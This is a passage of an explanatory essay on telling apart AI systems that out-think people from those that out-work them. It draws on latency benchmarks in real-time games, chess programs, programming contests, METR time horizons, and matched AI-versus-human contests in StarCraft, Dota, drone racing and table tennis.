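Small models that ran on the researchers' own hardware replied in under a tenth of a second but played little better than a program pressing buttons at random. Somewhat larger models held up best. Qwen-3.5 27B typically replied in 208 milliseconds, within the 250-millisecond step, and scored 0.18 on the live team coin task, compared with 0.21 when the game waited for its reply. Gemini scored slightly lower than Qwen on the live task, although its score had been nearly four times as high as Qwen's when the game waited. A simple bot that followed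 hand-written rules scored 0.34 on the live task, more than any of the language models.

More reasoning still helped when it fitted within the time step. Wang and colleagues gave models a memory and several rounds of reasoning before each move, which roughly doubled their latency. At 250 milliseconds, Gemini gained almost nothing from these additions, and at 40 milliseconds it did worse than without them. The small Qwen-3.5 9B went from 0.00 to 0.05 at 250 milliseconds, because its doubled latency of 186 milliseconds still fitted within the step.

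They also ran Gemini live in two existing tests with teams of agents, one about building and the other about cooking. At 40 milliseconds a step, its success rate fell from 45% to 40% in the building test and stayed at 55% in the cooking test. In the shooting game, it fell from 70% to 5%. A slow model can therefore do almost as well on a live clock, as long as little goes wrong in the world while it thinks.

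### Earlier evidence, and the missing human players

The basic result predates these 2026 models. *Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested three models against the built-in computer players of StarCraft II, a game in which players gather resources, build a base and command an army in real time. On the hard setting, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro won every game on the paused clock and GPT-4o-mini won 75%. None of them won a game on the live clock.

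On the easy setting, all three models won every paused game, but only GPT-4o also won live. It took an average of 27 seconds per decision, while GPT-4o-mini took 20 and Gemini took 99. GPT-4o-mini lost despite being the fastest, so speed alone wasn't enough even on this setting. These averages come from few games, and the opponent was weak enough to lose to a player that acted about twice a minute.

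In all five tests, careful reasoning helped when the clock was slow or paused, but often did more harm than good when it was live. The models that did best live differed between tests, mainly because the tests used different games, models and servers. The better live performers tended to be neither the fastest models nor the ones that reasoned most deeply. StartLux 27B, GLM-4.6, Qwen-3.5 27B and GPT-4o were each slower or reasoned less deeply than another model in the same test.

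None of the five main comparisons includes a talented human. Li and colleagues' models played only each other, and the shooting game's reference points were the hand-written bot and the random player. Park and colleagues reported scores for three people, but they were novices. All three finished the Super Mario level, while the best of 15 models covered about 38% of the distance on average. The clock was paused for the models in that game, so slow replies can't explain the gap. In StarCraft II, the novices won only a third of their games on the hard setting, where GPT-4o won every game with the clock paused but not with it running.

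These tests show how much delay lowers a model's performance, but they can't show how any model compares with a strong player. Someone near the top of StarCraft II or a shooting game would be a much higher standard than a novice or a simple bot, and the live scores are already low by easier standards.

### How far faster hardware has shortened the delay

Language models usually write no more than a few hundred tokens a second, though specialised systems can go faster. In the gomoku game that Tang and colleagues describe, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote about 120 a second. At that speed it could write 30 tokens in 250 milliseconds, or 80 in one step of RealtimeBench's Snake. Fitting its whole 1,501-token reply into a Snake step would take about 2,250 tokens a second, nearly 19 times its actual speed.

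Reply times in the 2026 tests better reflect what a player would experience, since they include reading and any network delay. The figures below are averages from Pan and colleagues for the first four models and medians from Wang and colleagues for the rest. The two studies used different games, so small differences between the two groups mean little.

| Model | How it ran | Reply time |
|---|---|---|
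| GPT-6.1-sol | Medium reasoning effort | 19.0 s |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | Sold for speed, reasoning off | 7.7 s |
| MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed | Sold for speed | 1.6 s |
| Jev | Scores a list of choices | 0.5 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reasoning off | 3.2 s |
| GPT-5.4 | Reasoning off | 1.5 s |
| Gemma-4 31B | Reasoning off, on the researchers' own chip | 0.3 s |
| Qwen-3.5 27B | Reasoning off, on the researchers' own chip | 0.2 s |

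MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, replied about 12 times as fast as GPT-6.1-sol, but it averaged only 5.95 on RealtimeBench. Its speed was also uneven. In Mario, half of its replies arrived within 0.88 seconds, but one in twenty took more than 13.6 seconds. In live play, the slowest few replies in a hundred can matter as much as the average, because a player who freezes for 13 seconds every so often will keep losing lives.

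Making GPT-6.1-sol itself fast enough would take more than the usual improvement from one generation of chips to the next. To fit into a single step of Snake, its median reply would have to come 21 times as fast, and the slowest 5% of its replies at least 52 times as fast. Developers might also use part of any speed gain for longer reasoning, which would add back some of the delay.

The distance to a model's servers also limits how quickly it can respond. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a signal took 33 milliseconds to travel to the provider's servers and back. That is a small part of a 250-millisecond step but most of a 40-millisecond one, so a distant model could hardly keep up with 40-millisecond steps even if it computed its answer almost instantly. No person could react to something new in 40 milliseconds either, so 250-millisecond steps allow a fairer comparison with people.

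At that setting, some models are already fast enough. Qwen-3.5 27B, running on a single chip, usually replies within the step. But even when the game waited for it, it scored only 0.36 on the single-player coin task, compared with 0.93 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Hardware that ran a model as good as Gemini at Qwen's speed would close much of the gap in this game between scores with the clock paused and scores with it running.

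## Telling out-thinking from out-working

Faster hardware lets an AI do more computation for each move, so it can start beating people without getting better at judging any single option. Chess is the clearest example, because programs have reached a high level with very different amounts of computation per move.

### Where chess programs put their labour

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in May 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in the three minutes allowed for an average tournament move. When the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked strong players to think aloud over a position, they typically considered only about four possible moves and a few dozen positions in all. His grandmasters considered hardly more moves and positions than weaker players did, but they considered better ones. If Kasparov worked the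 same way, he lost by only one point while examining about a billionth as many positions as Deep Blue. Deep Blue won mainly by out-working him, although its programmers had also given it some judgement by writing rules for scoring positions, with advice from grandmasters.

Two decades later, DeepMind's AlphaZero needed much less search. Its neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, so it can ignore most possibilities. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, while its opponent Stockfish, then the strongest conventional program, examined about 60 million. AlphaZero won 155 of their 1,000 games and lost 6. It did so with a thousandth of Stockfish's search during play, so it out-thought Stockfish rather than out-worked it. It still examined far more positions than any person could.

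AlphaZero trained beforehand on 44 million games against itself. A professional who played ten games a day for forty years would play about 146,000.

Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind removed the search. Their network, described in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), rates each legal move and plays the highest-rated one, without working through any replies. It reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on the website Lichess, with only a few minutes per side for each game. That is grandmaster level, but Lichess has its own rating scale, so the figure doesn't put the network above Carlsen's 2,882. The network's rating against other programs was only about 2,300. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the programs may exploit its weaknesses in ways that people don't, although the different pool of opponents or minor technical faults could also explain the drop.

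The search had been done earlier, to produce the training data. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) points out that Ruoss and colleagues were distilling a program that searches into one that doesn't. Their network learned from about 15 billion ratings by Stockfish, which searched for a twentieth of a second to produce each one. A single copy of Stockfish would have needed 24 years to produce them all.

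A network can also reach this level without copying Stockfish. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines BT4, a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project modelled on AlphaZero. BT4 learned from games that Leela played against itself using search. With search switched off, BT4 won all five games against a human player rated above 2,100, though five games are little evidence of how much stronger it is.

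During a game, these networks choose moves much as a grandmaster does, by recognising good ones from long experience. Neither side has time for much else in blitz, so it is reasonable to say that the network out-thinks the people it beats, though they could fairly object that it had far more practice. Search still adds strength, and the two leading programs both use it. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites an April 2026 list of chess programs that rates Stockfish at 3,652 and Leela at 3,444. By the Elo formula, Stockfish would take about 77% of the points in games between them.

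Researchers have run a similar test on language models by making them answer without writing out any reasoning. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5.5 correctly answered about half of the questions that take a person roughly three minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the equivalent time for GPT-6 Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes. That estimate is rough because most of the questions were too easy for Astra. This ability matters for live tasks because a model that can answer at once avoids most of the delay of writing tokens.

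### Speed, numbers and quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes three ways a mind could far exceed a human one. In Sotala's summary, a speed superintelligence thinks faster than people, a collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together outperform anything that exists now, and a quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter.

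A collective superintelligence out-works people, while a quality superintelligence out-thinks them. A thousand copies of an ordinary lawyer could read a thousand contracts in an afternoon without any of them having unusual insight. Bostrom illustrates quality with animals that can't learn what people learn, even when humans train them intensively. Extra time doesn't make up for that difference, so a chimpanzee given another year with a tenancy agreement still wouldn't find the worthless clause.

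Speed is harder to classify as out-thinking or out-working, because a faster mind gets more thinking done in the same time. The purest example of a speed advantage would be a copy of a person's brain running at ten times normal speed, since its judgement would be no better than the original's.

Testers can separate speed from quality of thinking by giving the person more time. Suppose an AI beats someone when each has an hour, and the person then gets ten hours for a fresh problem of the same kind. If the person now does as well as the AI did in one hour, the AI's lead came from speed. If the extra time makes little difference, the lead came from better judgement or from knowledge the person lacks. In a live computer game, testers can give the person more time by slowing the game down.

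### Twenty attempts at one problem

Repeated attempts can make a weak problem-solver look strong. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

An AI with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt ($p = 0.1$) would produce at least one right answer in twenty attempts ($k = 20$) on 88% of problems.

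That helps only if something can pick out the right answer. A student who hands in twenty different answers to the same sum has not solved it, and choosing one of the twenty at random is right only 10% of the time. Suppose instead that a checker accepts every right answer but also accepts a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones. If the AI keeps trying until the checker accepts something, the chance that the accepted answer is right is

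$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}.$$

With $p = 0.1$, 53% of accepted answers are correct if the checker wrongly accepts one bad answer in ten, and 92% are correct if it wrongly accepts one in a hundred. Much of the judgement then comes from the checker. In a programming contest, the organisers do the checking by running each program on test cases.

Attempts are seldom independent either. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran GPT-5 six times on each of its tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its success rate on these tasks overall was about half. If every attempt had an even chance, twenty attempts would solve nearly every task, but a model that keeps failing on a third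 of the tasks can't solve much more than two thirds of them.

*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) gives a rare measurement of how much retrying adds. On problems from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, a small Nvidia model scored 291 points with a single try. When a harness had the same model generate many different solutions, test them and improve them, it scored 468. The gold-medal threshold was 438.3, so the model needed the extra work to reach gold.

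A much larger version of the system attempted the 2026 problems during the contest, with the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the students. It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best student scored 498.27. However, the students could not write and test as many drafts as the AI before each submission.

Most live tasks allow no second attempt. A driver gets one try at a junction, and a negotiator can't take back an insult. A person or an AI can still try out options mentally before acting, if they have an accurate model of what each would lead to. Deep Blue could do this because the rules of chess determine the position after each move, but nobody has comparable rules for how a landlord will respond to an offer.

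### Contests on an equal clock

METR gave people and AI agents equal time in RE-Bench, a 2024 test with seven problems in AI research engineering, such as making a training program run faster. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR designed the problems so that most experts could make progress in eight hours. With two hours each, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents.

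The agents did best when METR divided their hours into many short attempts and kept the best result, which was possible because each problem came with a way to score it. People made better use of long stretches because they learned from what had gone wrong. The AI would have finished far ahead in a two-hour test and far behind in a 32-hour one.

Those agents ran on models from 2024, so the crossing point is out of date. METR has since compared people and AI at equal cost instead of equal hours, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes. The task was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In 82 steps, they had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% reduction took a person about 16 hours, worth about $2,500, and that most of those hours went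 into ideas that failed.

Six AI models each had up to $10,000 to spend on a run. GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvements that were confirmed when checked. METR estimated that AI gave better value than people only below a certain budget, which was no more than $3,300 for any of the models. The estimate of human costs is very uncertain, and newer models may do better. But the pattern matches RE-Bench, where AI did better on small budgets and people did better on large ones.

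In programming contests, people have lost that advantage over several hours. AtCoder, a Japanese company, invites twelve of the world's best competitors to its annual finals. The heuristic final sets one open-ended problem, such as finding the shortest set of routes for a fleet, and ranks the programs by score. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) reports that the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak (known as Psyho) beat an OpenAI model by 9.5% in the ten-hour 2025 final. The model led for much of the contest and finished second. Yoichi Iwata of AtCoder said that it was very good at raw optimisation but weaker at inventing new approaches, according to Particle.news' *Human Programmer Edges Out OpenAI Model by 9.5% in AtCoder Finals* (2025). The long hours tired Psyho but not the model, and he said that he was "barely alive" by the end.

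OpenAI won easily the following year. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the organisers had chosen a heuristic problem they thought would suit people. Psyho guessed that the human finalists would have needed at least a few more days to match the AI's score. If he is right, much of the AI's lead came from speed.

The algorithm final is better evidence of judgement. Its problems have exact answers, and Psyho says they demand a lot of thought and fairly little programming, so typing fast helps little. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best person scored 4,300. No human finalist solved the third or fifth problem in the seven hours available.

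Even so, that result doesn't show how much of the win was out-thinking. The system was a model with a small harness that let it use more computing during the contest. It failed several times on the fourth problem and took about three hours to solve it. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) says the judges test solutions during the contest, so both sides learn right away whether an answer is correct. For the heuristic final, AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) requires a five-minute wait between submissions and bans overnight submissions, but doesn't limit how many copies of a model may work on the problem.

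AtCoder separates out-thinking from out-working more carefully in its ordinary contests. For the longer heuristic contests, *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026) bars competitors from having an AI automatically produce many outputs and then selecting among them by score. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, used a similar method to win a four-hour AtCoder contest against 804 people. Its agent used several models to write programs in parallel and spent about $1,300 on computing. The win was real, but the agent was more like a team competing against people who each worked alone.

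None of these contests is live, since the problem stays the same while the competitors think.

### What METR's time horizon measures

METR's best-known measure also uses hours, which makes it easy to mistake for a measure of speed. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. METR pays experts to do each task and averages how long the successful ones take. It then fits a curve to the model's results. If a task takes a person time $t$, the model's chance of success is roughly

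$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance is one half. If $\beta$ is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks a quarter as long as $h$.

The hours therefore measure difficulty. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but it leaves the agents' working time out of the calculation. A model that took a week over a two-hour task would get the same credit as one that took ten minutes, as long as it stayed within the test's limits. METR also does not treat a large quantity of work as a long task. It counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people or many copies of a model could share them out. A long task is meant to be one that cannot be split so easily, such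 as debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault.

The measure is even less informative about live performance. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. METR's tasks involve no other agents, seldom require care with limited resources and rarely carry a heavy penalty for a mistake. A live game against a person usually involves another agent, a need to manage limited resources and heavy penalties for mistakes.

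METR has had trouble measuring the newest models. It estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the true value could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. In March METR corrected an error that had inflated recent models' results by up to about a quarter, and in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) it warns that the results depend increasingly on how the analyst fits the curve. By May METR considered any value above 16 hours unreliable, because it had too few tasks hard enough for the best models to fail.

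*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results from a harder set in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This is the latest usable figure, though it is second-hand.

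The same report includes tasks that no program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Repeated attempts help little on such tasks, because most of the difficulty lies in recognising a good answer. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that the tasks models can manage in those companies' everyday research are also much shorter than METR's chart suggests.

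### Setting up a matched comparison

To find out whether an AI out-thinks a person, testers have to equalise everything else that could decide the contest, and each choice about how to do that favours either the AI or the person.

| What to match | How to match it | Whom the choice favours |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | Both sides start and stop together | A short limit favours the AI, which writes faster. A long one has often favoured people, who learn more from their mistakes. |
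| Attempts | Both sides get the same number, including drafts that they test and discard | A single attempt favours whoever is more reliable. Unlimited attempts favour the AI, which can make more of them. |
| Copies | One person faces one running copy, or a team faces as many copies | Unlimited copies favour the AI, especially on work that divides easily. |
| Tools | Both sides get the same software and reference material | A ban on reference books favours the AI, which has learned from many of them already. |
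| Preparation | Neither side sees the problem beforehand | A familiar type of problem favours whoever has practised more, which is usually the AI. |

Preparation is the hardest factor to equalize, because nobody can give a person AlphaZero's 44 million practice games or take them away from AlphaZero. Testers can only report how much preparation each side has had and choose problems where it helps less.

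A single matched contest shows only who won, so it makes sense to vary how much work the AI does. Testers should begin with one copy of the AI, one attempt and the same time as the person. If the AI wins, they can keep halving its computing until the two sides are level. If it loses, they can add attempts or copies until it draws level. The amount they add or remove measures the gap, like a handicap in Go. An AI has an advantage in judgement if it still wins with a hundredth of its usual computing, but not if it needs 500 copies to win.

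An AI and a person given equal time may use very different resources. A person's brain runs on about 20 watts, while a large model may occupy a rack of chips that each use many times that. Giving both the same budget, as METR does, accounts for this, but the result then changes with the price of computing. Equal budgets may suit someone deciding whom to hire, but someone who will face the AI in person should want a test with equal time.

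### Whether enough fast work amounts to thought

One objection to distinguishing out-thinking from out-working is that thinking also consists of mechanical work. A grandmaster's insight comes from billions of neurons, none of which understands chess, so it may seem arbitrary to call that judgement and Deep Blue's search labour. The results can also look alike. In the second game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue passed up a chance to win pawns and played a quiet move that increased its control of the board. Kasparov found the move so human that he suspected a person had intervened.

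Testers can tell out-thinking from out-working by changing how much work a player does and measuring how its results change. This test doesn't depend on what the player is made of, so it works even though the objection is right that the machinery has no sharp line between the two. The objection is also right that an opponent at the board has no reason to care about the difference, since Kasparov lost either way.

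The amount of work matters because it grows quickly with each extra move searched. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking at every sequence of $d$ moves means examining about $35^d$ positions. A computer that is 1,000 times as fast can look only about two moves further ahead, because $35^2$ is 1,225. Good programs skip lines that can't matter, so they gain about twice as many moves from the same speedup, but the work still multiplies with each extra move. Sotala says more generally that an unpredictable world makes a planner do exponentially more work to consider a growing number of possibilities. He adds that the existence of such limits doesn't show that people are anywhere near them.

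Speed can therefore replace judgement when there are few enough options to check them all and the player can tell how each would turn out. Neither condition holds in a conversation or an unusual kitchen fire. A program that won by checking all the options will lose most of its advantage in such situations, but one that won by picking out the few worth considering may keep some of it.

### Whether talent compounds over a long project

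The software engineer Steve Newman makes a different argument in Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*. A large task breaks down into smaller tasks, which break down further. A less talented worker may plan twice as many steps and take twice as long over each, so the whole job takes four times as long. Each additional layer of planning multiplies the penalty again.

His example is an old puzzle. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles an hour, while a fly shuttles between them at 15. How far does the fly go before they meet? One person might work out each leg of the fly's journey and add up an infinite series. Someone who notices that the cyclists will meet in one hour, so the fly covers 15 miles, does better with much less work.

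If better judgement shows up as less labour, the two may seem impossible to separate over a long project. Newman undercuts this himself with a story about the mathematician John von Neumann, who supposedly gave the answer at once and explained that he had summed the series. He had taken the long route so fast that it cost him nothing. Speed can make up for a poor plan, and Newman's own model suggests by how much. If poor judgement doubles the work at each of $n$ layers and the AI is $s$ times as fast as the person, the two take equally long when

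$$2^n = s, \qquad n = \log_2 s.$$

An AI that is ten times as fast as a person takes the same time as the person at about 3.3 layers. With three layers it does eight times the work and still finishes first, but with four it does sixteen times the work and finishes second. The real penalty would be less regular, because workers notice a bad plan and change it, and sometimes neither speed nor talent helps, as with Newman's example of a crane operator, who can't go faster than the crane.

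So talent and labour can substitute for each other at a rate that depends on how many layers of planning a project has. This may partly explain why people did better in RE-Bench when they had longer. It also means that a short contest can make a fast AI with mediocre judgement look better than it would over a year. A live exchange lasting a few seconds has hardly any layers of planning, so speed matters more there, provided the AI's first idea is good enough to use.

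The distinction between out-thinking and out-working matters when someone wants to apply a result from one setting to another. The small Nvidia model reached a gold-medal score with many drafts and a way to test them, but scored 291 points without them. A company that gave it one chance to repair a failed payment system while customers waited should expect performance closer to the 291-point result.

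## Giving the AI human limits on sight and movement: games and sport

A contest can be unequal even when both sides get the same time and number of attempts, because one side sees more or moves faster. A goalkeeper who could watch the whole pitch from above and dive within a hundredth of a second would let in few goals, even if they understood little about football. Machines often have advantages like these in live games and sports.

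Testers can try to equalise a contest between an AI and a person by making the AI watch the game through the same view as the person, instead of letting it read the position of every object from the game's software. They can delay its reactions, cap how often it acts, and make its aim less precise so that it can't hit the exact pixel every time. They can also limit how long it practises, although developers seldom do.

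Language models mostly answer too slowly for real-time games. The AIs that have beaten strong players are smaller neural networks that respond in a fraction of a second, each trained for one game or sport.

### Dota 2: human reactions without human eyes

In Dota 2, two teams of five fight to destroy a building in each other's base. Each player controls one hero with its own abilities, a game lasts about 45 minutes, and a team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. In April 2019 OpenAI Five, a program from OpenAI, beat the reigning world champions, a team called OG, by two games to none. (Psyho, who beat a later OpenAI model at AtCoder, was one of its developers.)

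*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) gives OpenAI Five's average reaction time as 217 milliseconds and a typical human's as about 250. OpenAI Five typically had between 8,000 and 80,000 actions to choose from, and its reaction time stayed the same whatever was happening in the game. People slow down when they have many options, so the program's advantage in a crowded fight was probably much larger than 33 milliseconds.

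It also received data instead of a screen image. About seven times a second, it got some 16,000 values describing everything its team could see, such as the position and health of each unit. A person has to click around the map to find the same information and can't watch a fight while doing so. Five copies of the network controlled the five heroes, and all five received nearly identical information, so they had less need to communicate. Berner and colleagues chose this arrangement to study strategy rather than vision, and because drawing every frame of every training game would have taken too much computation. They don't believe it biased the comparison much. Dota 2 players might disagree, since knowing where to look is part of playing well.

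The match also used a reduced version of the game. OpenAI Five could play 17 of the 117 heroes, so OG could make little use of what they knew about the other hundred, including which ones might have worked well against the program. The developers removed items that let a player control several units at once, and OpenAI Five followed hand-written rules to buy its equipment.

Some of its play does suggest good judgement. It moved heroes around the map more often than people do, and it readily used powerful abilities that people tend to save for a better chance. It was also unusually good at judging when a badly wounded hero could still attack, though that may be partly because it read every hero's exact health at every step.

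### StarCraft II: what changed after the first matches

Rate of action matters more in StarCraft II, where one player may command hundreds of units. In January 2019, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind made public matches between its program AlphaStar and two professionals, TLO and MaNa. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* reports that AlphaStar had a delay of 350 milliseconds between perceiving something and issuing a command. It averaged 280 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO.

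On those figures, AlphaStar was slower than both its opponents, but many players concluded that it had won through superhuman speed and accuracy. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* calls this explanation mostly correct but hard to establish, because a count of actions doesn't measure how accurately each player uses the mouse, how many of the actions matter in combat or how much effort goes into moving the camera. A professional's total can include many repeated clicks that change nothing, while a program with a modest average can save its actions for a fight and aim every one of them perfectly.

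By October 2019 AlphaStar had stricter limits, which DeepMind (2019) had worked out with TLO's help. It had to move a camera around the map to see an area fully, as a person does. It could make at most 22 different actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). The rule still allows bursts, since all 22 actions could in principle come within one second.

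Its reactions had two sources of delay. AlphaStar took about 110 milliseconds to turn an observation into an action, and it decided in advance when to look next, on average 370 milliseconds later. If something unexpected happens at a random moment, the average wait for the next look is at least half that gap, so

$$\text{average reaction time} \geq 110 + \frac{370}{2} = 295 \text{ milliseconds}.$$

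The true average is higher if the gaps are uneven, because a random event is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one. But AlphaStar could choose to look more often once a fight had started. It was probably somewhat slower than a person to notice a surprise attack, but not necessarily slower during a battle.

AlphaStar still had some advantages over human players. It received a list of units instead of an image, so it never misread the screen. It could select groups of units anywhere on the map, and it could target places more accurately than a person outside the camera view, though less accurately inside it. A professional who reviewed its play approved the conditions and thought it didn't seem to exploit these extra abilities. Vinyals and colleagues attributed this to its early training to imitate human games.

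AlphaStar then played on the official European server, against opponents who had agreed to take part but didn't know which of their games were against it. It reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with each of the game's three races (playable factions), and its ratings put it above 99.8% of ranked players. Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI* makes clear that it still couldn't beat the very best players. It was within the top 0.15% of about 90,000 players, so more than a hundred people could have ranked above it.

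The ratings also varied a good deal between races, from 6,275 for Protoss to 5,835 for Zerg. On this server, a player rated $d$ points above an opponent wins with probability of roughly

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{568}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The Protoss version would therefore beat a player with the Zerg version's rating about 78% of the time.

The best evidence that AlphaStar improved by thinking better comes from testing it at three stages of training. When it had only learned to imitate human games, it ranked in the top 16% of players. After 27 days of playing against other versions of itself, it was in the top 0.5%, and after 44 days in the top 0.15%. The limits on its sight and speed stayed the same throughout, so it must have made better use of what it could see and do. But it practiced far more than a human could. Each version in training played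 16,000 matches at once, which over 44 days would amount to about 1,900 years of play at normal speed.

Vinyals and colleagues also trained simplified versions of AlphaStar with different action limits. Tightening the limit made AlphaStar much weaker, as it would a person. Loosening the limit also made it weaker, possibly because it spent more of its training on fine control of individual units and less on learning varied strategies.

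Some players reject the argument about action rates altogether. A former semi-professional, commenting on the forum version of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, says that skill at StarCraft is the ability to work out the right actions very fast, so a faster player is a better one. This is a fair point about speed of thought. A professional may immediately find a move that a weak player needs seconds to find, and that is not a physical advantage. But clicking exactly on a small moving target is a different ability, and there is good reason to limit it in a test of thinking.

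### Racing cars and drones

Gran Turismo Sophy, Sony's AI driver for the video game Gran Turismo, received a precise map of the track and the exact positions and speeds of nearby cars, which its human opponents had to judge from the screen. A team of top Japanese players outscored it in July 2021 and lost the rematch that October. Sony's researchers also retrained it with reaction delays of up to 250 milliseconds, which removed its advantage in reflexes but not its exact map, and its laps were still faster than the best human laps.

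Drone racing tests an AI against humans in the physical world. The human pilot wears goggles showing video from the drone's camera and steers by remote control. In 2022 an autonomous drone called Swift became the first to beat champion-level pilots head to head. According to *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026), Swift had two-lens depth vision on board and was trained with equipment that tracks a drone's exact position in the room.

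Without tracking equipment, the AI's lead narrows. *On Your Own* (2025) reports that another autonomous drone outperformed professional pilots in an arena that had the equipment but was only "competitive" with a champion in one that didn't.

The organisers of a race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 banned outside tracking. Each autonomous drone had one camera and an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation, and had to fly two laps through 11 gates. The drone from Delft University of Technology beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) called this the first such win in an international competition. The drone's semi-final run took 16.59 seconds. Killian, the pilot it beat in that round, later finished a heat in 19.71 seconds.

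The official results show no finishing time for any of the three champions in their heats against the Delft drone, and none for the drone in the final either. So the knockout provides no direct comparison of finishing times between the drone and the people it beat. The drone was clearly fast, but when pilots fail to finish, a race also tests who takes the right risks. Bahnam and colleagues found the same trade-off between speed and reliability among their own control networks, where the faster ones were less reliable. Their most reliable network succeeded in 88% of 43 flights.

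Fast Company Middle East says that allowing only a single camera and an inertial sensor, a rule the 2026 championship kept, "mirrors human perception". The rule brings the drone's senses closer to a human pilot's than before, but a pilot sitting in a chair can't feel the drone turn, while the autonomous drone measures every turn directly. The Delft drone also sent commands straight to its motors 500 times a second. Human pilots control only the overall thrust and rate of turn, and the drone's electronics control the individual motors. The network that flew the Delft drone was tiny, with three layers of 64 artificial neurons, which fits a task that needs precise control more than elaborate thought.

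In January 2026 the pilot Minchan Kim beat an autonomous drone from TII Racing, an Abu Dhabi team, by five heats to four. Nine heats are too few to show which was better. Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* says Kim often let the drone take an early lead, flew cleanly behind it and waited for it to crash. In the deciding heat the drone clipped a gate and couldn't recover. It had been the fastest autonomous drone at the event, with a lap of 12.032 seconds, according to Bernama, Malaysia's news agency. Aaesha Al Shehhi of TII Racing said Kim's advantage was that he could recover after a mistake, while changes in lighting and disturbance from nearby drones could make her team's drone lose control.

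### A table-tennis robot that can see spin

Ace, Sony AI's table-tennis robot, sees far better than any opponent. Nine cameras around the table track the ball, and three more units measure its spin. AIhub's *Sony AI table tennis robot outplays elite human players* (2026) describes how Ace combines these measurements with control trained by reinforcement learning and with fast, precise machinery. In one rally the ball clipped the net, and Ace changed its stroke in a split second.

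A person has to infer much of the spin from the opponent's stroke, so good players disguise their strokes. Ace measures the spin directly, which makes this deception much less useful. That gives Ace an advantage in eyesight and also removes part of what makes table tennis a contest of judgement.

Sony published the first results in *Nature* in April 2026, a year after the matches. Under official rules, Ace won three of its five matches against elite players, who were talented but not professional. Popular Science's *Table tennis robot defeats some of world’s best players* defines them as competitors with more than ten years' experience who trained for an average of 20 hours a week. Ace lost both its matches against players from Japan's professional league, Minami Ando and Kakeru Sone, though it won one game across the two. Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table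 Tennis Players* reports that Ace won one of two matches against professionals in December 2025.

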